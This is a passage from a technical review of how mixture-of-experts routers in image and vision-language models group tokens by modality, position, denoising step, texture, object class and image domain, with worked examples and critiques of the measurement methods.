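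Bo and colleagues' method, SMoES, sorts the experts in each layer into eight groups by how much text they receive and rewards the router for sending different modalities to different groups. It replaces the fixed labels "image" and "text" with a score that changes from layer to layer. In one version, a token's new score is a weighted average of its old score and the average score of the tokens it attends to. The weights are the lengths of the token's own vector and of the attention output. Suppose a text token has an image score of 0 and attends to tokens with an average score of 0.8. If the attention output is half as long as the token's own vector, the new score is (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0)/1.5, or about 0.27.

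This version beat the unguided router by 1.8% on image tasks and 6.2% on text tasks in DeepSeekMoE, and by 0.5% and 6.7% in OLMoE. To see how separate the experts had become, Bo and colleagues used an index that can be written with the balanced text share $s_i$ of each expert:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} |2s_i - 1|$$

The index is 0 when every expert has a share of 50% and 1 when every expert serves only one modality. The results for DeepSeekMoE show that more separation did not always mean better scores:

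| Training | Index | Equivalent split if all experts were alike | Overall change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided router | 0.18 | 59:41 | – |
| Fixed groups, no modality loss | 0.36 | 68:32 | +1.6% |
| SMoES with changing scores | 0.49 | 74:26 | +3.5% |
| SMoES with fixed image and text labels | 0.90 | 95:5 | −0.3% |

With the original labels, SMoES separated the modalities almost completely but lost the improvement. This may be because text tokens pick up visual information through attention, which makes their original label a poor basis for routing in later layers.

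Nearly half of the gain came without a push towards separation, as the second row of the table shows. In that version, the researchers grouped the experts in their original order and balanced the load only within each group. This looser balancing doubled the index, whereas removing the bias in Kimi-VL reduced the number of vision-exclusive experts. The two measures differ because the index gives little-used experts the same weight as busy ones.

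Separate expert groups can also speed up a model that runs on several chips. Bo and colleagues placed the expert groups of an OLMoE-based model on two chips according to the modality each group mainly served. On one test, the share of image tokens that had to go to the other chip while the model processed the prompt fell from 98% to 15%, and the first word of the answer arrived 10 to 22% sooner. This benefit depends only on where the tokens go, so it would remain even if the image and text experts computed similar functions.

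## Routing by position in the image

In V-MoE, an image classifier from 2021, patches from the same part of the picture tend to go to the same experts in the first few expert layers. The router may be using the position embedding, which is part of the vector it scores. But patches from the same place in different photographs also tend to look alike, because photographs often have sky at the top and the main object in the centre. A router that responded only to appearance could therefore produce the same groups.

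### Position grouping in V-MoE's early layers

Riquelme and colleagues studied how routing varied with position in V-MoE-H/14, which has 16 expert layers of 32 experts each, after fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet pictures. Images of 384 × 384 pixels give a 27 × 27 grid of 14-pixel patches, and one extra learned token brings the number of positions to 730. The researchers averaged each expert's routing weight at each position over many images. In the first few expert layers, the routers tended to distribute patches by position, but in the last few, the choice of expert followed the class of the pictured object.

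The routing weights also changed with depth. In early layers, the two chosen experts had similar, low weights. The top weight was sometimes close to 1/32 (about 0.03), the lowest possible value, which occurs when all 32 experts have equal weight. In the last layers, the top weight approached 1 and the second approached 0, although some patches still used both experts. V-MoE adds a little random noise to the router's scores, and this changed about 15% of the choices in earlier layers but only 2–3% in deeper ones.

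Position grouping is therefore clearest where the router scores experts almost equally, because a small but consistent influence can then decide which expert a patch goes to. A position embedding would add a fixed term to each expert's score for every patch at that position, just as a component shared by all image tokens would for every image token. If two experts' content scores usually differ by 0.02 and the position term raises one expert's score by 0.05 relative to the other's, the router will usually choose that expert at this position, whatever the patch shows. Attention and normalisation change the token before it reaches the first router, but they do not necessarily remove the position term.

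The early groups may also affect processing less than the maps suggest. V-MoE does not rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, so an early expert with a weight of 0.03 adds only 3% of its output to the token. The experts could compensate by producing larger outputs, which the routing weights would not show.

### Why a position map cannot identify the cause

Suppose a layer has two experts and processes photographs in which 90% of patches in the top half and 10% in the bottom half show sky. Router A sends all sky patches to expert 1 and all others to expert 2. Router B ignores appearance and sends 90% of top patches and 10% of bottom patches to expert 1.

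| Patches | Sent to expert 1 by router A | Sent to expert 1 by router B |
|---|---|---|
| All in the top half | 90% | 90% |
| All in the bottom half | 10% | 10% |
| Sky in the top half | 100% | 90% |
| Sky in the bottom half | 100% | 10% |

A position map shows only the first two rows, which are the same for both routers. For both, knowing whether a patch is in the top or bottom half reduces the uncertainty about its expert by 0.53 bits out of 1. Among sky patches alone, position gives no information about the expert under router A, but 0.21 bits under router B. Comparing similar-looking patches at different positions would therefore separate the effect of position from that of appearance.

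Changing the input would be a more direct test. If researchers shift a picture sideways by a whole number of patches, a router that responds to appearance should keep sending each piece to the same expert, while one that responds to position should keep the same expert at each place in the grid. Randomly shuffling the patches of many pictures gives every place the same mix of content, so any position pattern that remains must come from the position embeddings. A plain grey picture also works because its patches are identical, so only the embeddings can make their routes differ. Researchers could also leave the picture unchanged and remove the embeddings or swap them between places.

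Most of these inputs would be unlike the training data, and attention would spread the effects of a change to other patches. The first expert layer would give the clearest result because few attention steps come before it. Riquelme and colleagues published their maps without such an experiment. They suggested the appearance explanation, in which an expert learns to handle features typical of corners, backgrounds or central objects.

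### Measurements that bear on the two causes

*MEOX* (2026), which describes an encoder for satellite data, tests whether routers assign experts by absolute position. It measures the normalised mutual information between a patch's position and its top expert, which is 0 when position gives no information about the expert. The value was only slightly above the baseline, so the paper found no evidence of a fixed spatial pattern, though it notes that attention could still carry position to the router.

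In satellite images, a patch's appearance depends little on its position, because there is no sky along the top edge and no photographer centring the subject. This largely removes the ambiguity between routing by position and routing by appearance. But it also gives the router less reason to use position, which helps little in predicting what a patch contains. A router trained on ordinary photographs might use position more.

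Some evidence suggests that appearance affects routing in later layers, even when tokens contain position information. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) divides trained vision networks into experts and routes each token by its similarity to a set of fixed average tokens. In layer 11, truck-like classes had similar routing to one another, as did shark-like classes, but the two groups differed noticeably. This agrees with the findings for V-MoE's late layers but does not establish what causes the grouping in early layers.

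In some networks, the router receives no position embedding. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, added experts to convolutional networks that label every pixel in street scenes. The router receives the features of one region at a time, so any grouping by position would have to come mainly from appearance. When the researchers compared region sizes on one of their two datasets, all six networks were most accurate with a 3 × 3 grid. With regions that large, appearance and position would be hard to tell apart in a map of the router's choices, because road fills much of the bottom row and buildings or sky fill much of the top.

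### Position and denoising step in image generators

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it over many steps. At each step, the network receives the current noisy picture, the step number and usually a class label or text description. Routing can therefore depend on the step as well as on position and content.

Fei, Fan and colleagues (2024) analysed a small version of their image generator, DiT-MoE, in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers to 16 Billion Parameters*. This version has 12 expert layers, each of which sends every token to two of its eight routed experts. Like V-MoE, it adds position embeddings to the tokens. The researchers generated 50 pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 250 steps per picture, and counted how often each expert received patches from each of 256 positions.

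In layer 0, the choice of expert depended strongly on position. By layer 9, the router spread the patches from each position much more evenly across experts. The image's class made little visible difference in any layer, possibly because the model receives the class as an input and does not have to recognise it.

Routing also depended on the denoising step. During roughly the first 50 steps, the routers concentrated tokens on fewer experts, and after about step 100 they spread them more evenly. Fei and colleagues connect this to how diffusion models form the coarse layout first and add detail later.

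Their position maps combine all 250 steps, so they cannot show whether the grouping comes from the position embeddings or from the emerging picture. A map of the first step alone could show this, because the input is then pure noise with the same statistics everywhere. Any consistent difference between positions must therefore come from the position embeddings. This test would be like the shuffling test, but with an input the model handles every time it generates a picture.

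Early layers may also have less use for experts. When Fei and colleagues put experts in only half the layers, the model reached a lower loss with experts in the deeper half than in the shallower half. In *Expert Race*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that routers in the shallow layers of image generators learn assignments poorly, especially when the input is very noisy. They attribute this to the network's design, which makes early layers contribute too weakly to the final output, and add a separate training loss at each layer to help. Routers in early layers may therefore group patches by position partly because they have learned few other distinctions.

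### Generators without absolute position embeddings

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which leave the token vectors unchanged. Inside attention, each patch has a query vector, which is compared with the key vectors of other patches to decide how much information to take from each. Rotary embeddings turn these vectors by angles that depend on position. The score between patches $i$ and $j$ becomes

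$$q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on how far apart the patches are. The two-dimensional version uses separate angles for rows and columns.

The router's input then has no explicit position term. If every token in a picture were identical, attention would return the same result everywhere, and the router would treat all positions alike. In a real picture, position can still affect routing through the information that attention collects. For example, a patch at the left edge has no neighbours on its left from which attention could collect information.

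Language models provide evidence that this indirect route can carry position. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, trained a simple classifier on the token vectors at the first expert layer of OLMoE, which uses rotary embeddings. The classifier identified which half of a 256-token sequence a token came from 91.7% of the time and the correct block of 16 tokens 41.8% of the time (chance is 6.3%), but it could not distinguish odd positions from even ones.

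A router of similar complexity could therefore detect approximate position, though the experiment does not show that OLMoE's router does so. The result may also apply less well to images, because patches in an image generator usually attend to the whole image. Tokens in a language model attend only to earlier tokens, which may itself reveal their position in the sequence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DyLoMo-DiT*, measured how much position matters in a generator with rotary embeddings. Their model splits each token into four parts, and a separate router sends each part to six of 16 experts. At low noise levels, it runs its middle layers three times, and the routers choose again each time. The researchers compared the choices for 2,048 images:

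| Two sets of choices compared | Experts in common, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Same patch, first and second run through a layer | 4.61 |
| Same position in two different images | 2.57 |
| Random choice | 2.25 |

Two patches at the same position share only 0.32 more experts than random choice would give, and position probably doesn't explain all of that difference. The random figure, 6 × 6/16 = 2.25, is correct only if the router uses all experts equally. At the lowest noise level measured, the effective number of experts was 15.0, which raises the expected overlap to at least 6 × 6/15 = 2.4. Unequal use could therefore account for about half of the difference. But the comparison averages over layers, so it could hide stronger grouping in the first few.

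The denoising step had a much larger effect. The model's noise levels run from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for pure noise. Routing barely changed over most of this range but switched abruptly between levels 550 and 560, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.41 bits. The divergence between images and text in large vision-language models is similar, at 0.2 to 0.5 bits. On one side of the switch or the other, 47% of the experts did more than 80% of their work. As in DiT-MoE, the routers used fewer experts when the picture was noisier, with the effective number falling from 15.0 at level 50 to 9.2 at level 950.

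In normal use, the stated noise level matches the actual amount of noise, so these counts cannot show which of the two affects routing. Li and colleagues separated them by giving the model a picture with one amount of noise while stating another. They compared levels on opposite sides of the switch, in the three expert layers before the repeated ones. In 95.5% of cases, routing was closer to the usual pattern for the stated level than to that for the actual noise. The routers therefore responded mainly to the stated level.

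The same method could separate the effect of position on routing from that of appearance by giving a patch the position information of another place in the grid. The noise result does not predict the outcome, because the network receives the noise level explicitly in every layer, while a model with rotary position embeddings uses position only in attention.

Maps from DSMoE, another recent generator, fit the appearance explanation better. In *MoECa*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted which patches went to each expert over the whole denoising process. Some experts mainly received patches from small areas with complex structure, while others covered broad, smooth areas such as backgrounds. Experts also differed in the denoising stages at which they were most active. DSMoE uses two-dimensional rotary embeddings, so its tokens contain no added position vector. However, detailed objects often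 appear near the centre of ImageNet pictures, so an expert for detail could look much like an expert for the centre.

Three existing versions of DSMoE would allow a better comparison. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Training of Diffusion Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trained the same small model with absolute embeddings, one-dimensional rotary embeddings and two-dimensional rotary embeddings. They compared the versions on picture quality and training loss. The two-dimensional version produced better pictures than the absolute one, scoring 39.84 against 45.13 on FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Position maps for the three versions would show how much of the grouping depends on absolute embeddings, without giving the models unusual inputs.

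## Routing by texture, object part and object class

A patch's position affects routing most clearly in the first few expert layers of an image model. In deeper layers, each expert tends to receive patches with similar content, which may be a plain texture, a part of an object, such as an eye, or a whole class of object.

### Labelled experts in LIMoE

Mustafa and colleagues ran COCO photographs through LIMoE-H/14 and looked at the patches routed to each expert in block 18 of 32. Their labels for the experts include solid textures, striped textures, eyes, hands, wheels, doors, food and words. One layer can therefore group patches at several levels of abstraction. A solid texture is visible within a single patch, but a piece of a door may look like any other painted wood. To recognise the door, the router probably needs information that attention has brought in from neighbouring patches.

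These labels describe example patches, and the choice of examples affects how specialised an expert looks. For the smaller B/16 and B/32 models, the researchers showed some of the patches that the router assigned with the highest confidence, because it was hard to analyse all of the thousands of patches the experts received.

Suppose an expert receives 200 patches that show wheels, with routing probabilities of about 0.9, and 800 patches that show a mixture of things, with probabilities of about 0.5. The 30 patches with the highest probabilities would all show wheels, but a random 30 would include only about six that do. The highest-probability patches therefore show which content the router matches most strongly to the expert, but not what the expert mostly processes.

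Load balancing makes an expert likely to receive a mixture of different kinds of patches. With 32 experts in a layer, an even share is about 3% of the patches, and eyes probably fill much less than 3% of an ordinary photograph. An expert labelled "eyes" must therefore receive either many other patches or far less than an even share.

*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* groups the patches that reach an expert into clusters of similar ones and displays samples from a single cluster. This selection can also exaggerate specialization, because an expert that handled five unrelated kinds of patch would seem to handle only one.

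Two numbers would describe a labelled expert better: purity, the share of its patches that fit the label, and coverage, the share of all fitting patches that it receives. Mustafa and Riquelme report that most LIMoE models have an expert that processes all image patches containing text, which is a claim about coverage. If 1% of patches contained text and this expert processed 3% of all patches, its coverage would be 100% but its purity only 33%.

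### Object classes in V-MoE

Riquelme and colleagues measured grouping by object class without choosing example patches. They ran ImageNet pictures through V-MoE-H/14 and made a map for each of its 16 expert layers, with a row for each of the 1,000 classes and a column for each of the 32 experts. Each cell holds the expert's average routing weight across patches from pictures of that class. If an expert had a weight of 0.8 for half of the patches in flamingo pictures and was not used for the other half, its cell in the flamingo row would hold 0.4.

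The early layers showed no class pattern. In the last few layers, each expert received high routing weights for a small set of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and low weights for the rest. The researchers saw similar patterns before they fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, so the grouping did not depend on that step. However, pre-training was also a classification task, with about 18,000 classes.

The maps order classes and experts differently for each layer. Sorting can make random variation look more regular than it is, but the early layers showed no class pattern even after sorting, so sorting alone is unlikely to explain the pattern in the late layers.

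A class label applies to the whole picture, so these maps count the grass behind a dog as "dog". A strong class pattern could arise because the router sends the dog's patches to particular experts, or because attention has spread information about the dog to the grass and the router then sends both to the same experts. Separate maps for object and background patches would distinguish these cases.

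Even in the late layers, V-MoE does not assign each class to one expert. Riquelme and colleagues counted the experts each picture used across all its patches, and most pictures used most of the experts in every layer. This count is very sensitive because a single patch is enough for an expert to count as used. A picture has 730 tokens, each sent to two experts, which makes 1,460 selections per layer. An expert that received only 0.3% of them, a tenth of an even share, would get about four and would almost always be counted. The two findings are therefore compatible, because the patches of a class favour certain experts while a few of them go to nearly all the others.

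Mutual information would put a number on a pattern that readers otherwise have to judge by eye. In *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023), the calculation starts from $c_{ij}$, the number of times the router selects expert $i$ for samples of class $j$. Dividing each count by the total gives a joint probability $p_{ij}$, and the row and column sums give $p_i$ and $p_j$. The mutual information is then

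$$I(E;Y) = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

With two equally common classes and two experts, the mutual information between class and expert is 1 bit if each class has its own expert. It is 0.12 bits if one class sends 70% of its patches to the first expert and 30% to the second, and the other class does the reverse.

*MEOX* used the normalised version for land-cover class as well as for position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values for a patch's class and its top expert ranged from 0.027 to 0.123. Random reassignment gave averages of at most 0.0003, so the connection is not due to chance. But it is weak, equivalent to splits between about 60:40 and 70:30 in the example with two classes.

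### Models that route whole images

Two other studies found class grouping in image classifiers, but their routers assigned whole pictures to experts. *ViMoE* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2024) started from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and copied its MLPs to make the experts. For classification, its router read only the class token, an extra token that gathers information from all the patches and is used to predict the class. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, it routed each patch separately.

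Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, ran a much smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. An ordinary convolutional network turned each picture into one vector of 512 numbers, and a router sent this vector to two of eight experts, which predicted the class.

| Model and task | Unit routed | Where classes separate |
|---|---|---|
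| V-MoE, classification | patch | last few of 16 expert layers |
| ViMoE, classification | whole image | last two of 12 expert layers |
| ViMoE, segmentation | patch | mainly the last of 12 expert layers |
| Rokah and colleagues, classification | whole image | the only expert layer, at the end |

Class grouping is less surprising when the router handles whole images. By the last layers of ViMoE, the class token must contain enough information to identify the class, so a simple router can easily sort images by class. In the first layers, the token contains little information from the patches, which may be why the router there did not send images of the same class to the same expert.

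The segmentation result avoids this problem because the router handled patches, and Han and colleagues gave each patch the label that covered most of its pixels. In the last layer, each expert specialised in certain classes, and objects of one class in different pictures mostly went to the same expert. Unlike V-MoE's maps, these assignments separate an object from its background.

Rokah and colleagues found that most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts served many classes. With ten classes and eight experts, an even load gives each expert 1.25 classes' worth of routing probability, so the narrow experts were about as specialised as an even load allows. The result is evidence about late layers only, because the router received features that the rest of the network had already shaped for classification.

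Han and colleagues also compared the two kinds of routing in models with experts in the last two layers only. With patch routing, the average picture used 14.3 of the 16 routed experts, while with whole-picture routing each picture used two, one per layer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.1% for patch routing and 84.2% for whole-picture routing. Routing whole pictures therefore worked as well as spreading their patches over nearly all the experts, at least when every layer also had an always-on expert.

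Experts also seem to matter less in the layers without class grouping. ViMoE's accuracy was 84.2% with eight experts in only the last two layers, and 84.3% with them in all 12. The original network without experts scored 83.1%, and an ordinary network enlarged to use the same computation as the two-layer version scored 83.6%. *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification* (Videau, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for models that routed patches and were trained from scratch. A small transformer scored 79.9% without experts, 80.5% with experts in two late layers and 80.7% with experts in every second layer.

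Han and colleagues suggest that a dataset needs only a certain number of groups. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off with two experts in each of five layers, four in each of three layers, or eight in each of two layers. These setups give 2⁵ = 32, 4³ = 64 and 8² = 64 possible routes for an image. If the images were spread evenly over 64 routes, each route would handle about 16 of the 1,000 classes. However, the estimate rests on small differences in accuracy and includes routes that the router may not use.

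### Why image generators group less by class

DiT-MoE showed almost no class grouping in any layer, perhaps because it is given the class as an input and does not have to recognise it. A classifier must produce different outputs for different classes, so training should make patches from different classes easier to tell apart in its last layers. A generator's output depends on what belongs in each part of the picture, and a patch of blue sky needs much the same processing whether the picture shows a bird or an aeroplane.

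The generator's router could still use the class, since information about it influences the tokens. The balancing loss may discourage this. Fei and colleagues write their loss as a sum over the patches of one image, whereas V-MoE balances its experts over a batch of many images. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of dogs and cars, and there are two experts with one used per patch:

| Routing | Balance over the batch | Balance within each image |
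|---|---|---|
| Dogs to expert 1, cars to expert 2 | even | all on one expert |
| Top half to expert 1, bottom half to expert 2 | even | even |

A loss computed over the whole batch does not penalise grouping patches by class or by position, while a loss computed over each image penalises only grouping by class. A per-image loss could therefore explain why DiT-MoE's routers grouped patches by position, but this has not been tested. Fei and colleagues varied the strength of the loss, but they compared the resulting training losses rather than the class maps.

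Like their position maps, their class map combines all the denoising steps, which could hide some class grouping. A map of only the last steps, when the picture has little noise left, might show more of it.

*Routing Matters in MoE* (2025) adds class-related guidance to the router of an image generator called ProMoE. The router compares tokens with learned prototypes, and an extra contrastive loss makes meaning influence the choice of expert more strongly. The added loss suggests that the designers found ordinary routing too weakly related to content, but it does not explain why the relation was weak.

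### Image domains in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models receive far more varied pictures than ImageNet classifiers do, including medical scans, diagrams and satellite images. Marsili and colleagues tested whether the token vectors in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL form groups by the kind of picture. They sampled image patches from 12 datasets, found each patch's nearest neighbours among the vectors, and calculated how many had the same label:

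$$P_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled patches, $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ patches closest to patch $i$, and the last term is 1 when patches $i$ and $j$ have the same label and 0 otherwise. If three of a patch's five nearest neighbours share its label, that patch scores 0.6. The purity $P_k$ is the average over all patches.

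The researchers calculated purity with three sets of labels: the dataset a patch came from, its average colour and its position in the picture. Each set had 12 categories of equal size, so random neighbours would give a purity of about 8%. Purity was by far the highest for the dataset across the layers of both models. For text tokens, part of speech gave higher purity than the dataset did.

Marsili and colleagues conclude that colour and position do not explain how image vectors are organised, but sharpness, texture or image resolution might explain part of the grouping that the study attributes to meaning. Datasets differ in appearance as well as subject. Tissue slides share a stain and a magnification, charts have thin lines on a white background, and photographs have blurred edges and shadows. The average colour of a patch captures little of this.

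The measure also favours the dataset label. A patch's neighbours can include other patches from the same picture, which always share its dataset but can differ in colour and position. Because the vision encoder mixes information across a picture, these patches may well be close together. If six of a patch's ten nearest neighbours came from its own picture and the other four were random, the expected purity by dataset would be 63%, even if different pictures in a dataset had nothing in common. Excluding neighbours from the same picture would remove this effect.

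A second version of the test used three domains (medicine, mathematics and satellite images) with two datasets from each. Domain again gave the highest purity for image patches. Quirks of a single dataset are therefore a less likely explanation, but two sets of satellite images still share a viewpoint and a range of textures.

Purity also describes the router's input vectors, not its choice of experts. The router reduces each vector to one score per expert, and vectors can differ in ways that do not affect these scores. If the second entry of every router row is zero, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are far apart but get identical scores. Purity can therefore be high even when routing does not depend on the domain. The routing records of MoEMB provide stronger evidence. Photographs and document pages went to largely different experts, though the two also differ in style.

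### Related classes and shared experts

Marsili and colleagues studied actual routing choices within one dataset, TinyImageNet, which contains small pictures in 200 classes. They recorded the experts chosen for 100 pictures of each class. They counted an expert as active in a picture if it received at least $m$ of the picture's patches, and included it in the set for a class if it was active in at least 60% of that class's pictures. They repeated this with $m$ at 3, 5, 8, 12 and 16, so the result does not depend on a single value of $m$.

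The 200 classes form 19,900 pairs. For classes $a$ and $b$ with expert sets $S_a$ and $S_b$, the overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}$$

Some classes use common experts and so overlap with almost every other class. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted $\mu_{a,b}$, the average overlap of $a$ and $b$ with all the other classes, and divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of overlap across all pairs:

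$$Z(a,b) = \frac{J(a,b) - \mu_{a,b}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two classes have 40 experts each in a layer and share 30 of them. Their overlap is 30/50 = 0.6. If their overlap with other classes averages 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, their score is (0.6 − 0.45)/0.05 = 3.

The researchers compared these scores with semantic distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. Classes further apart in the tree tended to share fewer experts. The correlation was −0.38 in Qwen3-VL, −0.35 in Kimi-VL and −0.34 in Gemma-4. These models have different routers, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

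Semantic distance accounts for 14% of the variation in overlap in Qwen3-VL and 12% in the other two models (the squared correlations). WordNet distance is a rough measure of how related two classes are, which would lower the correlation. The scores are also averaged over all layers, so layers with little class grouping may dilute the effect. The reported p-value below 0.001 is less informative than it looks, because each class appears in 199 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

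Related classes often look alike, so a correlation with meaning could partly reflect appearance. To address this, Marsili and colleagues examined five pairs of related classes more closely. Trains and freight cars look similar, but jellyfish and sea slugs differ considerably in appearance and background, as do tabby cats and golden retrievers. All five pairs shared more experts than unrelated classes did, and several scored above 3 in intermediate layers.

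This is suggestive, but the router handles patches rather than whole animals. A cat and a dog have different outlines, but patches showing their fur, eyes, noses or paws can look alike. Five pairs are also too few to separate meaning from appearance. A better test would measure the visual similarity of patches for all 19,900 pairs and check whether semantic distance still predicted shared experts among pairs that looked equally alike.

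Sharing was strongest in Qwen3-VL's intermediate layers, whereas V-MoE's class grouping was strongest at the end of the network. This difference fits the models' tasks. V-MoE predicts the class after its last layer, while Qwen3-VL has to generate the next word of an answer and may need information about the object earlier.

### Reading router rows as words

Marsili and colleagues also tried to identify an expert's subject without running any pictures through the model. Their method, ExpertLens, treats an expert's router row as if it were a token vector, since the expert scores highest for tokens that resemble its row. A language model's last step multiplies a token vector by an output matrix $U$ to score every entry in the vocabulary. ExpertLens applies the same matrix to the router row $w_i$ of expert $i$:

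$$z_i = U\,w_i$$

The ten highest-scoring entries describe the expert. If they include "tumour", "biopsy" and "clinical", the expert probably receives medical tokens. Qwen3-VL itself classifies the entries by whether they belong to medicine, mathematics or remote sensing, and an expert gets a domain label if at least nine of the ten belong to that domain.

The labels predicted routing fairly well. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, the method labelled 23 experts as medical, 44 as mathematical and 34 as remote-sensing. On image patches from six datasets, each group was most active on the datasets from its own domain. The pattern was similar for text, except that the mathematical experts matched their domain less well. Other layers showed broadly the same pattern. Because this test uses the router's choices, it supports domain grouping more directly than the purity measure does. Marsili and colleagues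 also used the labels to choose which experts to fine-tune.

The number of labelled experts suggests that the labels are too broad. ExpertLens marks 2,768 experts as mathematical, 1,103 as medical and 1,290 as remote-sensing. After accounting for the published overlaps between these groups, about 4,630 of the model's 6,144 experts (75%) have at least one label. So many of a general-purpose model's experts are unlikely to specialise in three fairly narrow subjects.

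The method of judging words may explain part of this. The instructions tell the model to count digits, mathematical symbols and fragments of words, so an expert whose row decodes to "1", "0" and "=" is labelled mathematical even if it handles dates or prices. Marsili and colleagues acknowledge such errors, including "ly" and "ness" labelled as medical terms and a line break as a remote-sensing term.

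The decoding step is also ambiguous. Adding the same vector $v$ to every router row changes all the experts' scores for a token by the same amount, so the router's choices and weights stay the same. But every decoded row changes from $Uw_i$ to $Uw_i + Uv$. If the rows in a layer share a large component, the decoded words partly describe that component, which doesn't affect which expert the router picks. This may matter for Qwen3-VL, because its developers trained it with an auxiliary balancing loss, and *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* found that such a loss makes router rows more alike. Subtracting each layer's average row before decoding would leave only the differences that affect routing.

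## What an expert responds to compared with what it is sent

A label such as "wheels", "dogs" or "medical images" describes the patches a router sends to an expert. It may not describe what the expert computes, because the expert has its own, much larger matrices, which may pick out different features than the router does.

Suppose each patch vector has two entries, the first for graininess and the second for vertical edges. An expert's router row is (1, 0), so its score depends only on graininess, but the size of its output depends only on vertical edges:

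| Patch | Vector | Router score | Size of the expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Tall grass | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Smooth railings | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

This expert detects upright blades in grass. It adds nothing to gravel, even though gravel gets the router's highest score for this expert. It would respond most strongly to railings, but the router does not send it any.

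*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses data with a similar structure. The examples fall into clusters, and each cluster has its own features that determine the right answer. The router has to identify an example's cluster, and the expert then has to use that cluster's features to find the answer. In the experiments, non-linear experts learned this division but linear ones did not.

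A class label can also correlate with a texture. If most deer in a set of photographs stand in long grass, an expert that responds to fine texture will look like an expert for deer.

### How closely training ties the router to its experts

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* that a standard router has no access to the experts' weights and learns by trial and error which expert suits a token. The task loss connects the router and the experts only indirectly.

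In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three language models to see whether experts with similar router rows also have similar weights in the matrix that switches their neurons on. The squared correlation averaged 0.40 in DeepSeekMoE, 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.15 in Grok-1, where the relation turned negative in later layers. A router row therefore carries limited information about its expert.

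Experts with different weights can still perform similar computations. In Grok-1, the experts' weights were almost unrelated, yet the experts produced very similar outputs for each token in a short test sentence.

Lv and colleagues used an extra loss to align routers with experts. They treat each router row as a sample token, feed it to all the experts, and add a penalty if another expert responds more strongly than the row's own expert. In a language model with 15 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.5% to 64.6%. The gain suggests that ordinary training leaves some mismatch between routers and experts, but that this lowers accuracy only slightly.

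### Sending every picture to every expert

*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) measured routing and response separately in a small convolutional image model with five blocks. All images pass through the first three blocks, and a router then sends each whole image to two experts out of 4, 8 or 16, depending on the version of the model. Each expert has its own copy of the last two blocks and its own output layers. The experts are narrower in versions that have more of them, so every version has about 46 million parameters.

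The model was trained on 100,000 unlabelled pictures from STL10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The task was to match two copies of the same picture that differed in crop, colour and blur. It gave no direct reward for grouping pictures by class.

The pictures the router sent to each expert suggested that experts specialised in familiar categories. On 8,000 test pictures from ten classes, individual experts tended to receive mainly animals or mainly vehicles. The pictures with the highest router scores for an expert often came from a single class, such as trucks, birds or planes. In the four-expert version, the router sent two copies of a picture, altered in crop and colour, to the same two experts 79% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

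The researchers then bypassed the router and sent every picture through every expert, measuring the strength of each response by the length of the output vector. Among the STL10 pictures, which cover only ten classes, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer. On THINGS, a set of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy pictures with fine detail.

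THINGS also comes with scores for 66 properties, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". They derive from about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. Using one picture for each of the 1,854 objects, Tangtartharakul and Storrs predicted every expert's router score and response strength from these properties. In the table, r² is the share of the variation that the prediction captured in pictures left out of the fit, and the properties are the three with the largest weights:

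| Expert | Routing, r² | Properties that predict routing | Response, r² | Properties that predict response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | furnishings, electronics, metallic | 0.14 | electronics, black, transport |
| 1 | 0.53 | animals, powdery or earthy, food | 0.13 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals |
| 2 | 0.54 | furnishings, transport, electronics | 0.20 | transport, long and thin, electronics |
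| 3 | 0.42 | animals, food, body parts | 0.14 | animals, body parts, flying or sky |

The properties predict about half of the variation in router scores but at most a fifth of the variation in response. The mismatch is clearest for Expert 1, which is sent animals, earthy things and food but responds mostly to patterns. The other three experts' responses match their routing more closely. For Experts 2 and 3, two of the three properties listed are the same in both columns, so routing was a partial guide to response in this model.

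The low r² values also weaken the case for the new labels. All 66 properties together leave about 87% of the variation in expert 1's response unexplained, so "fine-grained pattern" is an incomplete description too.

### How much the response measure can show

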